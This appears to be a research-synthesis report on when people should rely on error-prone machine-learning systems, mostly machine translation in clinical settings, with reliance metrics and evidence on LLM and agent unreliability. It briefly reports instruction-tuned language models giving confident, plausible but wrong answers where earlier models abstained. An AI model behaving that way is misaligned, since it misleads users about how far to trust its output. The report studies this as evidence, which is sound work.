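# When to rely on an unreliable machine-learning system, and how to recover from its errors

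## What does it mean to rely on a system to the right degree?

Machine-learning systems find patterns in many examples and apply them to new material. They translate text, suggest diagnoses and answer questions. Their outputs are often right, but a wrong output can look much like a right one, so users must decide each time whether to accept the output, check it, or turn to a person instead. For example, a physician in an emergency department has written discharge instructions in English for a patient who reads only Chinese. The instructions explain the diagnosis, which medicines to take and when to come back. Google Translate produces a Chinese version at once, and the physician, who reads no Chinese, must decide whether to hand it over.

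*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) put this decision to 65 physicians. One of the English sentences gave a diagnosis of epilepsy with breakthrough seizures and recommended, among other drugs, a week of "clonazepam bridge", a short course of one drug to tide the patient over. In the Chinese translation, the diagnosis became something like "seizure of seizure", and "bridge" became part of the drug's name. Bilingual physicians rated the error life-threatening. The same physicians also rated 15 of the 28 sentences accurate, even though the researchers had picked error-prone material. A doctor who refused every translation would have withheld many instructions that the patient could have used.

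### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. The physician who hands over the sheet relies on the translation, whatever she thinks of it. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take this distinction from older research on automation and illustrate it with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, go a little further and say that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

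The distinction matters when gathering evidence, because asking people about their trust is much easier than watching what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports both for the same participants. Their answers on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately with how often they followed the system's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice they followed was right.

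Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are good enough for the purpose and rejecting those that are not. Over-reliance is accepting an output that is not good enough, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is. In most experiments "good enough" means correct, because the system and the participant answer the same question, such as whether a hotel review is fake. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) points out that translation is different, because the system produces a sentence in another language and the user decides whether to share it. That decision depends on the use. A clumsy translation may be good enough for a chat about breakfast but not for instructions on a dose of medicine, and the harm of wrongly rejecting a translation varies just as much.

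### The right average and the wrong cases

People can rely too much or too little on a system overall, but even those who rely on it the right amount can accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a system that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct, and a user who accepts seven. The user's acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, even if some of the recommendations they accepted were wrong.

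Suppose a system makes recommendations on ten yes-or-no questions, seven of them correct, and a user accepts seven. If the user accepts the seven correct recommendations, all ten final decisions are right, because rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves the right one. If the user instead accepts one wrong recommendation and rejects one correct one, eight decisions are right. Two such swaps leave six right decisions, and three leave four. Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% at the same acceptance rate.

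What happens to a user who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, and accepts 70% of them more or less at random? Such a user accepts 70% of the correct recommendations, which yields 49 right decisions in a hundred, and rejects 30% of the wrong ones, which yields another 9. The expected accuracy is 58%. Accepting everything would have given 70%. In general, if a share p of the recommendations is correct and the user blindly accepts a share a, the expected accuracy is

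ap + (1 − a)(1 − p),

which rises with a whenever the system is right more than half the time. For a user with no eye for errors, every rejection lowers the expected number of correct decisions (though not necessarily the expected harm, if wrong acceptances are the costlier kind). A good eye has limits too. A user who accepts fewer than 2p − 1 of the recommendations, here 40%, will always end up below the system's own accuracy, however well chosen the rejections are.

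Schoeffer and colleagues sometimes use "over-reliance" to mean accepting a larger share of a system's recommendations than it gets right, and "under-reliance" to mean accepting a smaller share. By those definitions, the user who made four right decisions out of ten did neither. Counted case by case, the same user over-relied three times and under-relied three times. The case-by-case sense is more useful to the physician, because she has to decide whether to accept a particular recommendation for a particular patient.

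Deciding case by case whether to follow a system can be more accurate than a blanket policy only when something the user can see correlates with the system's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could identify, from random errors, which don't. If all the errors are random, the most accurate policy is to always follow the system if it outperforms the person on average, and never follow it if it does worse.

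### Fluency and adequacy

The most visible quality of a translation is its fluency, which is how natural it sounds in its own language. Adequacy is how fully it conveys the meaning of the source. If "take one tablet twice a day" became an idiomatic Chinese sentence meaning "take two tablets once a day", the translation would be fluent but inadequate. A stilted sentence with the right dose and timing would be adequate but not very fluent. For most medical purposes adequacy matters more, although a sentence can be so garbled that the reader gets nothing from it.

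Neither the patient nor the physician in the emergency department can easily judge the translation's adequacy. The patient can tell whether the Chinese reads smoothly but cannot compare it with the English. The physician knows what she meant but cannot judge the fluency or adequacy of the Chinese. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested how fluency errors and adequacy errors separately affected 452 people in a public museum. Those who did not know both languages often over-relied on the translations, which the researchers attributed to a lack of alternatives and of ways to evaluate the translations.

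### Measuring who switches, and when

To find out whether advice changed a person's mind, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have decided without it. Research on human advice has long used a design called the judge-advisor system, in which the participant decides alone, receives advice, and then decides again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simple measures of reliance from this tradition. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the advice. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the advice on a continuous scale, such as an estimate of a price. Both measure how much people rely on advice but not whether the advice was correct, so a participant who switched only to correct advice could have the same switch fraction as one who switched only to wrong advice.

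Schemmer and colleagues therefore sort the switches by whether the person or the system was right. With yes-or-no decisions, there are eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision. They keep only the four in which the advice disagreed with the first decision, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
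|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the fraction of cases in which a person switches their answer when they started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the fraction in which they keep their answer when they started out right and the advice was wrong. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both. The researchers regard that as a theoretical goal, since nobody can spot random errors.

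They tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews, and the advice was deliberately wrong on half of them. Among those who received the advice without any explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. In other words, participants switched in about 30% of the cases where they should have and about 28% of the cases where they should not have. This suggests that they mostly stuck to their first answer, whatever the quality of the advice, although the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. In the group that also saw which words had influenced the system, the switching rates were about 39% and 31%, so their switches followed the quality of the advice somewhat more closely.

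The practical reason to measure acceptance of correct advice and rejection of wrong advice separately is that a combined figure can improve while one kind of error stays the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from participants accepting more of the correct advice. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

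The switching measures also have drawbacks. Suppose a person starts with the wrong answer, receives wrong advice that agrees with it, and keeps the answer. This is over-reliance by the ordinary definition, since the person accepted an output that should have been rejected, but it is one of the four combinations that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. They defend the omission partly on ethical grounds, distinguishing advice that leads a competent person to abandon a correct answer from advice that merely fails to correct someone who would have been wrong anyway. That seems fair for measuring the effect of the advice, but the omitted cases count as much as the others when measuring how many patients go home with a wrong instruction. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions have no first step, because the person sees the task and the output together, and that people who have committed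 to a first answer may cling to it.

The definitions need a further adjustment for translation. Ki and colleagues asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether a Spanish translation of COVID-19 guidance was safe to share, then showed them feedback about its quality and asked again. They defined over-reliance as changing a correct decision to an incorrect one after the feedback, and under-reliance as staying with an incorrect one, so every wrong final decision counts as one or the other. Among participants whose feedback was a backtranslation (the Spanish text put back into English by machine), over-reliance was 7.2% and under-reliance 21.1%, consistent with their final accuracy of 71.6%. Both terms describe reliance on the feedback, so a user who decides to share a bad translation and still shares it after seeing a warning has under-relied on the feedback, even though they have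 over-relied on the translation.

The field has not agreed on a standard measure of appropriate reliance, so readers who compare results across experiments have to check how each one measured it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments. Ten used the overall shares of correct advice accepted and wrong advice rejected, ten used the switching approach, and two sorted outcomes by whether the system's influence helped or harmed. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no particular expertise.

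### Confidence-weighted accuracy

The other common approach asks participants how sure they are. It suits translation because it needs no first decision and no recommendation from the system. Mehandru and colleagues had each physician say whether she would hand over a sentence and rate her confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. They then computed confidence-weighted accuracy, an idea that goes back to educational testing in the 1960s:

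CWA = (1/S) Σ ± c/5

Here S is the number of sentences and c is the stated confidence for each. The sign is plus if the decision was right and minus if wrong. The score runs from −1 (always wrong and always certain) to 1 (always right and always certain).

Suppose a physician judges three sentences and is right at confidence 5, right at confidence 2 and wrong at confidence 4. Her score is (5/5 + 2/5 − 4/5)/3 = 0.6/3 = 0.2, while her plain accuracy is two out of three. If she had been wrong at confidence 1 instead of 4, her accuracy would be the same but her score would be 0.4. A physician who handed over all 28 sentences in the study with full confidence, without reading them, would have scored (15 − 13)/28, or about 0.07.

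The researchers chose the measure because it seemed to combine two parts of appropriate reliance, making correct decisions and having calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the judgement turns out right, so that a person who claims to be 60% sure is right about 60% of the time. The formula does not do the second job. Suppose a physician has a chance q of being right on some sentence and states confidence c. She gains c/5 with probability q and loses c/5 with probability 1 − q, so her expected score is

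q(c/5) − (1 − q)(c/5) = (2q − 1)c/5.

If q is above one half, this grows steadily with c, so she does best by claiming full confidence, whether her real chance is 55% or 95%. If she thinks q is below one half, she can give the opposite answer, which puts her chance above one half. Reporting her doubt honestly therefore loses her points unless q is exactly one half.

This can affect the results even if participants don't know the formula. Imagine two physicians who are each right 60% of the time. One always states a confidence of 5 and has an expected score of 0.20. The other always states 3, which is arguably the calibrated answer, and has an expected score of 0.12. An aid that raised the second physician's confidence to 5 without making her more accurate would increase her expected score by two thirds. The Brier score avoids this problem. It penalises the squared gap between the stated probability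 and the outcome, so if the true probability is q and the stated probability is p, the expected penalty, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², is smallest when p equals q.

Confidence-weighted accuracy also has a wider scale than plain accuracy, which makes gains on the two measures hard to compare. Correcting one wrong decision at confidence 4 raises accuracy by 1/S and confidence-weighted accuracy by 1.6/S, even if confidence stays the same. Ki and colleagues found an average gain of 15.3% on the weighted score and 8.3% on accuracy, and interpreted the larger gain as evidence that feedback helped people make accurate decisions with well-calibrated confidence. Feedback may have had that effect, but comparing the two gains can't show that it did. Confidence-weighted accuracy is safest to read alongside plain accuracy and average confidence, which together show where a change came from.

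### Three ways to improve reliance

Measures of this kind can show that people rely badly on a system without showing what to change. Robertson's (2023) dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, *Designing for Reliability in Algorithmic Systems*, set out three approaches and applied them to machine translation and to the matching algorithms that assign students to public schools. She argued that both are hard cases because the people involved may have conflicting needs or be unable to assess the output directly.

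The first approach is to teach users what a system can and cannot do, including which inputs it handles well and how to express what they want within those limits. A physician who knew that medical shorthand such as "clonazepam bridge" translates badly could write a plainer sentence instead. Robertson's second approach is to evaluate systems against people's actual uses, needs and goals. An average quality score over general text is weak evidence of how well a system translates discharge instructions, and a school-matching algorithm can meet its designers' criteria while failing the families who depend on it.

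Her third approach is to help users recover after the system has failed. She and Mark Díaz had already studied this in *Understanding and Being Understood* (Robertson and Díaz, 2022), which looked at people chatting through machine translation. The users' limited language skills made mistranslations difficult to detect. In a chat, the other person can at least reply that something makes no sense. The patient with the Chinese sheet reads it at home, perhaps days later, and would need a way to reach someone at the hospital who could answer in Chinese.

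## Why are the failures of machine-learning systems hard to predict?

The physician with the discharge sheet often can't tell wrong translations from right ones by how they look or by the kind of sentence being translated. Either clue would be enough to make an error-prone translator manageable. The errors are hard to predict partly because of how the systems produce their output and partly because of how people generalise from the outputs they have already seen.

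### Fluent output that is wrong

Older translation systems tended to fail visibly. Most were statistical systems, which stored short phrases with their likely translations and pieced each sentence together from them. When a word was missing from the store, the system often left it untranslated. A neural system produces its translation one word at a time, basing each word on both the source sentence and the words it has already produced. If the source is unfamiliar, the earlier words can influence the next word more than the source does, and the result may be a normal-looking sentence with little connection to the source.

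*Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) estimated how often this happens, using 36 systems, half neural and half statistical, built to translate TED talks into English from six languages. For a Farsi phrase that corresponded to "get smarter incentives", one statistical system produced a garbled phrase with a Farsi word still in it, and one neural system produced "there's a lot of gamers". An English reader would notice the Farsi word but would see nothing wrong with the sentence about gamers.

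The neural systems consistently produced more of these fluent but inadequate translations than the statistical ones, but even the worst, a Chinese system trained on general text, did so in less than 2% of cases. The researchers suspected that the true share was lower, because their automatic measure of fluency was too generous. But their measure of adequacy caught only gross failures. They set its threshold using pairs of unrelated sentences, so a translation counted as inadequate only if it resembled the correct one about as little as a random sentence would. "Take two tablets once a day" would probably have passed as a translation of "take one tablet twice a day", because the two share most of their words. The 2% figure is therefore little help in estimating how often a system makes the errors that matter most on a discharge sheet.

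Martindale's dissertation, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, measured believability, which is how likely a reader who does not know the source language thinks it is that the translation has the right meaning. These judgements depended mostly on fluency, but also on how plausible the content was. In Martindale's tests, seeing the output of two neural systems helped intelligence analysts judge more accurately whether a text was relevant. Adding the output of a rule-based system, which works from hand-written rules, helped them identify relevant entities, such as people and places. A likely reason is that different systems fail on different sentences, so a disagreement between them shows the reader where to be careful.

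Neural systems have replaced statistical systems in everyday use, so the comparison between them is now only of historical interest. The neural systems of 2019 were also small by current standards, so their error rates do not apply to current systems. The underlying problem remains, as the "clonazepam bridge" error in Google Translate showed.

A similar change took place in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The early ones often gave no usable answer, so users could at least see that something had gone wrong. Later ones, which developers had trained to follow instructions, nearly always answered, and many of the answers they gave in place of non-answers were plausible but wrong. The researchers note that this training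 usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Training shapes a system's output for the kinds of input in its training data. For other kinds of input, the system will usually still produce an output, which may be good or bad. For example, a translation system that picks the most probable next word will always pick one, even if every candidate is poor.

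*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) tested systems on subject areas missing from their training data. The statistical translations were mostly adequate but not fluent, while the neural ones were mostly fluent but not adequate. Unfamiliar text therefore made the neural translations less adequate but left them largely fluent, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can judge only their fluency.

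Martindale and colleagues tested how further training on TED talks affected translation systems that had been trained on general text. They used BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The neural Farsi system's score rose from 22.2 to 27.9, the Korean system's from 11.6 to 17.2 and the German system's from 34.6 to 39.9, while the Russian system's stayed at 28.6. The extra training also reduced the share of fluent but inadequate translations. Someone using one of the general systems could not have told from the output that it was poorly prepared for talks.

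This also limits what a user can learn from a published accuracy figure. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!* that accuracy on a fixed test set does not show how far to trust a system on data from elsewhere. Suppose a translation system gets 95% of news sentences right but only 60% of sentences in clinical notes full of abbreviations. The physician would be wrong to apply the 95% figure to her discharge sheet. To adjust it, she would need to know which of her sentences resemble the training data, which she has never seen.

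### Abilities that do not follow human expectations

When a colleague solves a hard problem, we reasonably assume they can solve an easier one of the same kind. People make similar assumptions about language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked participants to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then let them revise the estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 tasks in subjects from mathematics to law.

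For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough that a small language model could learn to predict them fairly well. But the abilities of the models they were judging did not follow the same pattern. Meta's Llama 2 tracked the players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. It also got an economics calculation right but failed at basic arithmetic. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident about the question that the model got wrong.

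This can make a more capable model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After trying both, a user gives the weaker model only arithmetic but assumes that the stronger one can do all three. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model answers 100 and gets them all right, while the stronger model answers 300 and gets 200 right. If a right answer adds 1 to a model's value and a wrong answer subtracts k, the weaker model is worth 100 to this user and the stronger one 200 − 100k. The stronger model is the worse choice whenever k is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

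The researchers then estimated how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight real models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best match, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When they weighted wrong answers to suit a user who wants 99% certainty, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. That ranking is weak evidence, since the gap is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from predictions of what people would believe. The scores themselves are more informative because, with that weighting, they roughly measure how much doubt people would have about a model's wrong answers. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean that people's confidence in those answers would still average a little over 60%, whichever model they were using.

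Zhou and colleagues examined whether people could use how hard a question seemed to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. The models were less accurate on questions that people found harder, so perceived difficulty helps somewhat. But almost no level of difficulty was low enough for the models to be reliable, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on the harder questions. Other participants checked the models' answers. Easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check, were the only questions on which the models made few errors and the checkers missed few of them.

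These results predate most models that reason through intermediate steps before answering. In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in slightly later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. They picked these examples by hand, so the collection cannot show how common the faults were.

More recent evidence also shows uneven abilities. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the result. However, when METR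 asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to apply when success is hard to define. A user who has seen a model write excellent code could easily expect too much of its judgement.

### Different results from the same request

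A request that works once may fail the next time. Many systems choose words partly at random, and turning this off does not remove all the variation. Servers process many requests together and may add up numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the last digits of a sum. If two candidate words are almost tied, that difference can change which one the system picks, and all the later words depend on that choice.

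Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the variation in agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They turned the randomness off in the models that allowed it. For each task they calculated a consistency score,

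(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The wording of a request also mattered. Many models did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, even though most coped well with technical faults such as a tool that stopped responding.

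Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones, even as accuracy rose. Newer models' confidence ratings came closer to their actual success rates. But on the general tasks the ratings got no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the latest models they got worse. A model that succeeds 80% of the time and rates its confidence at 80% on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its user still cannot tell which fifth of the outputs to reject. Rabanser and colleagues tested only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, so these results may not hold for agents in general.

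Developers also update their systems, and an update can change which inputs a system gets wrong. Suppose a translation system gets 10 sentences in every 100 wrong, and a physician has learned that these are always the ones with abbreviations, which she sends to a human translator. After an update, the system gets only five wrong, but none of these contain abbreviations. She still sends the ten sentences with abbreviations to the translator, although the system would now get them right, and she passes the five wrong translations on to her patients, who received none before the update.

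Changing the training data can change which inputs a system gets wrong. Two of Martindale and colleagues' neural Farsi systems had almost the same BLEU scores, 22.2 for one that had learned from film subtitles and 21.3 for one that had learned only from TED talks. For the phrase about smarter incentives, the subtitle system produced "have a more subtle motivator", which is fairly close, while the TED system produced the sentence about gamers. Even without an update, a system can get worse as the websites and databases it works with change, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time.

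### What a higher average leaves out

METR's best-known measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it expects success four times out of five. For GPT-5, METR's 2025 figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. METR has since added tasks and measured more capable models, so the gap between the two figures is more useful here than the figures themselves.

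To calculate the horizons, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For P to equal 0.8, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4. GPT-5's two horizons differ by a factor of about 5.5, which makes β about 0.8. The same curve would put its 90% horizon at about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute. These last two figures are only illustrative. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the simple curve fits poorly in that range.

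METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons. If the ratio between them stayed at GPT-5's level, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. It would be far more capable than GPT-5 but would still fail more than one in five tasks that take a person a full working day.

Users also can't predict from an average success rate which tasks will fail. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If users could tell these groups apart, they could give the model only the tasks it always completes.

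The averages are uncertain for the newest models. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks on that page, and METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's measurements and performance on real work is growing. He writes that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This is one commentator's reading of company data, but it is consistent with METR's finding about messier tasks.

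### Will better models solve the problem?

Better models do help, especially people who cannot check the output at all. The physician who reads no Chinese benefits from every fall in the error rate, as long as she uses the system for the same things as before. For people who can check, the result also depends on how careful they remain. If a share e of the outputs is wrong and the user catches a share c of the errors, the share of outputs that are wrong and get through is

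e(1 − c).

If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and the user catches 90% of the errors, 10 errors get through in every thousand outputs. If the error rate falls to 2% but the user grows complacent and catches only 40% of the errors, 12 get through. The catch rate would have to fall a long way, from 90% to 50%, to cancel out the improvement.

It is unclear whether people relax that much. Zhou and colleagues found that participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as difficult. They warned that models which almost never decline to answer may lead people to trust them too much at first. But they did not follow the same people as errors became rarer, so they could not show that people check less when that happens.

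Rare errors are also harder to learn from, even for people who stay careful. Someone who reads 50 outputs from a system that is wrong 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of seeing no errors. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, that chance is about 61%, and the user may have no idea where it fails. Vafa and colleagues' model of human judgements suggests that missing these errors matters, since it predicted that people would revise their expectations 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer but only 32% of the time after a right one.

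People may also use a better system more often and with less supervision. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate and no pattern to its failures can be helpful when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. Even if supervision stays the same, the number of errors can rise with use. Suppose a hospital translates 100 discharge sheets a month by machine, and 10 contain a serious error. A better system cuts the error rate to 2%, so the hospital starts using it for 1,000 sheets a month. Now 980 sheets have no serious error, but 20 do, twice as many as before.

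## How do people judge reliability without help, and does practice improve it?

Most translation apps, like many other machine-learning systems, don't indicate whether a particular output is right. People then go by what they can see, such as how smoothly a translation reads or whether a recommendation matches their own opinion. These cues are easy to use and often help, but each tends to miss certain kinds of error, and people may never learn which kinds, even with experience.

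### How well the translation reads

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, asked 89 American adults to read five machine translations of news passages and rate how much they trusted the system. After each one, participants saw a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again. Everyone saw the same good machine translations except in the fourth position, where 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a disfluent one, and 28 saw a misleading one that read well but had the wrong meaning.

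Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation, then recovered fully after the next good one. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change among people who saw a good translation. The researchers had expected it to lower trust more than the disfluent one did. A comprehension question confirmed that participants who saw the misleading translation had taken the wrong meaning from it, and the human translation then showed them the right one.

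This was a pilot with one example of each error. The researchers did not check whether participants noticed the contradiction, so some may not have realised that the machine translation had misled them. The disfluent passage was so garbled that half of the people who had understood all the good translations got its comprehension question wrong, so it was reasonable to lose trust after reading it. It is more worrying that people lost so little trust after a translation with the wrong meaning.

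The pilot measured only trust, but Xiao and colleagues' museum study also measured what people did. Visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four Spanish messages with English translations, each describing a place she had been. For each message, they said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

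The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors whose type depended on the participant's group. One group saw fluency errors that did not affect the choice of picture, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where "aol" should have been "tree". The other two groups saw adequacy errors, such as a Spanish sentence about several small screens translated as "There were several girls in glasses". For one of these groups, the correct picture showed screens with women in glasses on them, so the error was harmless. For the other, the correct picture showed plain framed screens and the wrong one showed a girl in glasses, so the error suggested the wrong picture.

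The results depended heavily on how much Spanish people knew:

| Knowledge of Spanish | Participants | Errors they noticed | Accuracy when the error was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None | Lower |
| Some | 353 | Fluency errors only | Lower |
| High | 36 | All types | No significant change |

Knowing some Spanish was therefore not enough to catch the errors that mattered. People with no Spanish missed even the fluency errors, which is odd because English speakers had spotted them when the researchers tested the materials. But only about 21 people with no Spanish saw each type of error, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to notice them. The result for highly proficient people comes from about 12 people per error type.

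Participants' confidence also did not fall significantly when the translation was misleading, although those who knew less Spanish were less confident overall. Xiao and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to a lack of alternatives and of ways to assess the translations. The task itself also contributed, because participants had to choose a picture and could not ask for help. People who had seen misleading errors were more likely to say that they had compared the Spanish with the English, but this did not make up for a lack of Spanish.

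In their study of chats through machine translation, Robertson and Díaz also found that people judged overall quality by fluency. People can still catch some errors this way, but a fluent sentence from a neural system is weak evidence that the translation is correct.

### Whether the system agrees with you

People who have their own opinion can compare it with the system's. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge a model by how often it agrees with them on questions where they feel sure. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, then saw the model's prediction and gave a final answer. The first experiment had 301 participants and gave them no feedback on whether they or the model had been right.

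The first 20 questions were ones that people in an earlier test had felt sure about. Depending on the participant's group, the model agreed with the majority of people on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All three models were right on 14 of the 20 questions (70%). The majority had also been right on 14, so the model that always agreed with it was right on the same ones. The model that agreed least was wrong on six of the questions that the majority had got right, but right on all six that the majority had got wrong.

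Participants then answered ten more questions, on which people felt unsure and all the models made the same predictions. Those who had seen the most agreement followed the model significantly more often than those who had seen the least. The trend was similar whether the model was right or wrong. Participants also rated the model that had agreed more often as more accurate, although it was not. They relied least on the only one of the three models that could have corrected all six of the majority's confident mistakes.

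The cue works well for people who are nearly always right when they feel sure. Suppose a person is right on a share h of the yes-or-no questions that they feel sure about, the model is right on a share m, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

A = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

People who assume they are always right when they feel sure will estimate a model's accuracy by how often it agrees with them on those questions. If they are right on 95% of those questions, a model with 90% accuracy will agree with them on 86%, and their estimate will be close. If they are right on only 70%, the same model will agree with them on 66%, and they will think it much less accurate than it is.

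People instead overestimate a model's reliability when they make the same mistakes as the model. The model with the highest agreement in Lu and Yin's study would have looked perfect to anyone who always sided with the majority, even though it was wrong on 30% of the questions. Even a good estimate based on questions that people feel sure about may not apply to the questions they find difficult, where they most need advice.

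In the second experiment, with 466 participants, Lu and Yin waited until the last ten questions to reveal the model's accuracy on the first 20, which was either 50% or 80%. Participants relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer made a significant difference. People therefore seem to judge a model by agreement mainly when they don't know its accuracy.

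The third experiment, with 402 participants, varied how sure people felt when the model agreed or disagreed with them. Disagreement on questions where they felt sure made them rely on the model less if they had also felt sure about most of the questions where it agreed, but made no significant difference if they had been unsure about most of those. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore ignore signs that a model is wrong. This result is less secure than the first experiment's, because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model. To make them comparable, the researchers analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on at most eight of the 12 early questions, so the comparison was no longer fully randomised.

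The physician who reads no Chinese cannot use agreement as a cue, because she has no translation of her own to compare with the machine's. Someone who knows a little of both languages can compare the words they recognise.

### Practice with immediate results

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people can learn where a translation system fails. A mental model is a person's understanding of what a system does well and badly. The researchers recruited 45 people online and gave them 16 short passages of spoken French, which Whisper, a widely used speech system, had translated into English. Each passage came with a multiple-choice question. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine translation or request a professional one. A language model then answered the question from the resulting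 English text, so participants could not score points through general knowledge.

A right answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each professional translation the participant requested. In a four-sentence passage, the deduction was 3 points per sentence, so requesting all four translations left no points. If the language model gave a wrong answer because the participant had missed a serious error, the participant lost 6 points.

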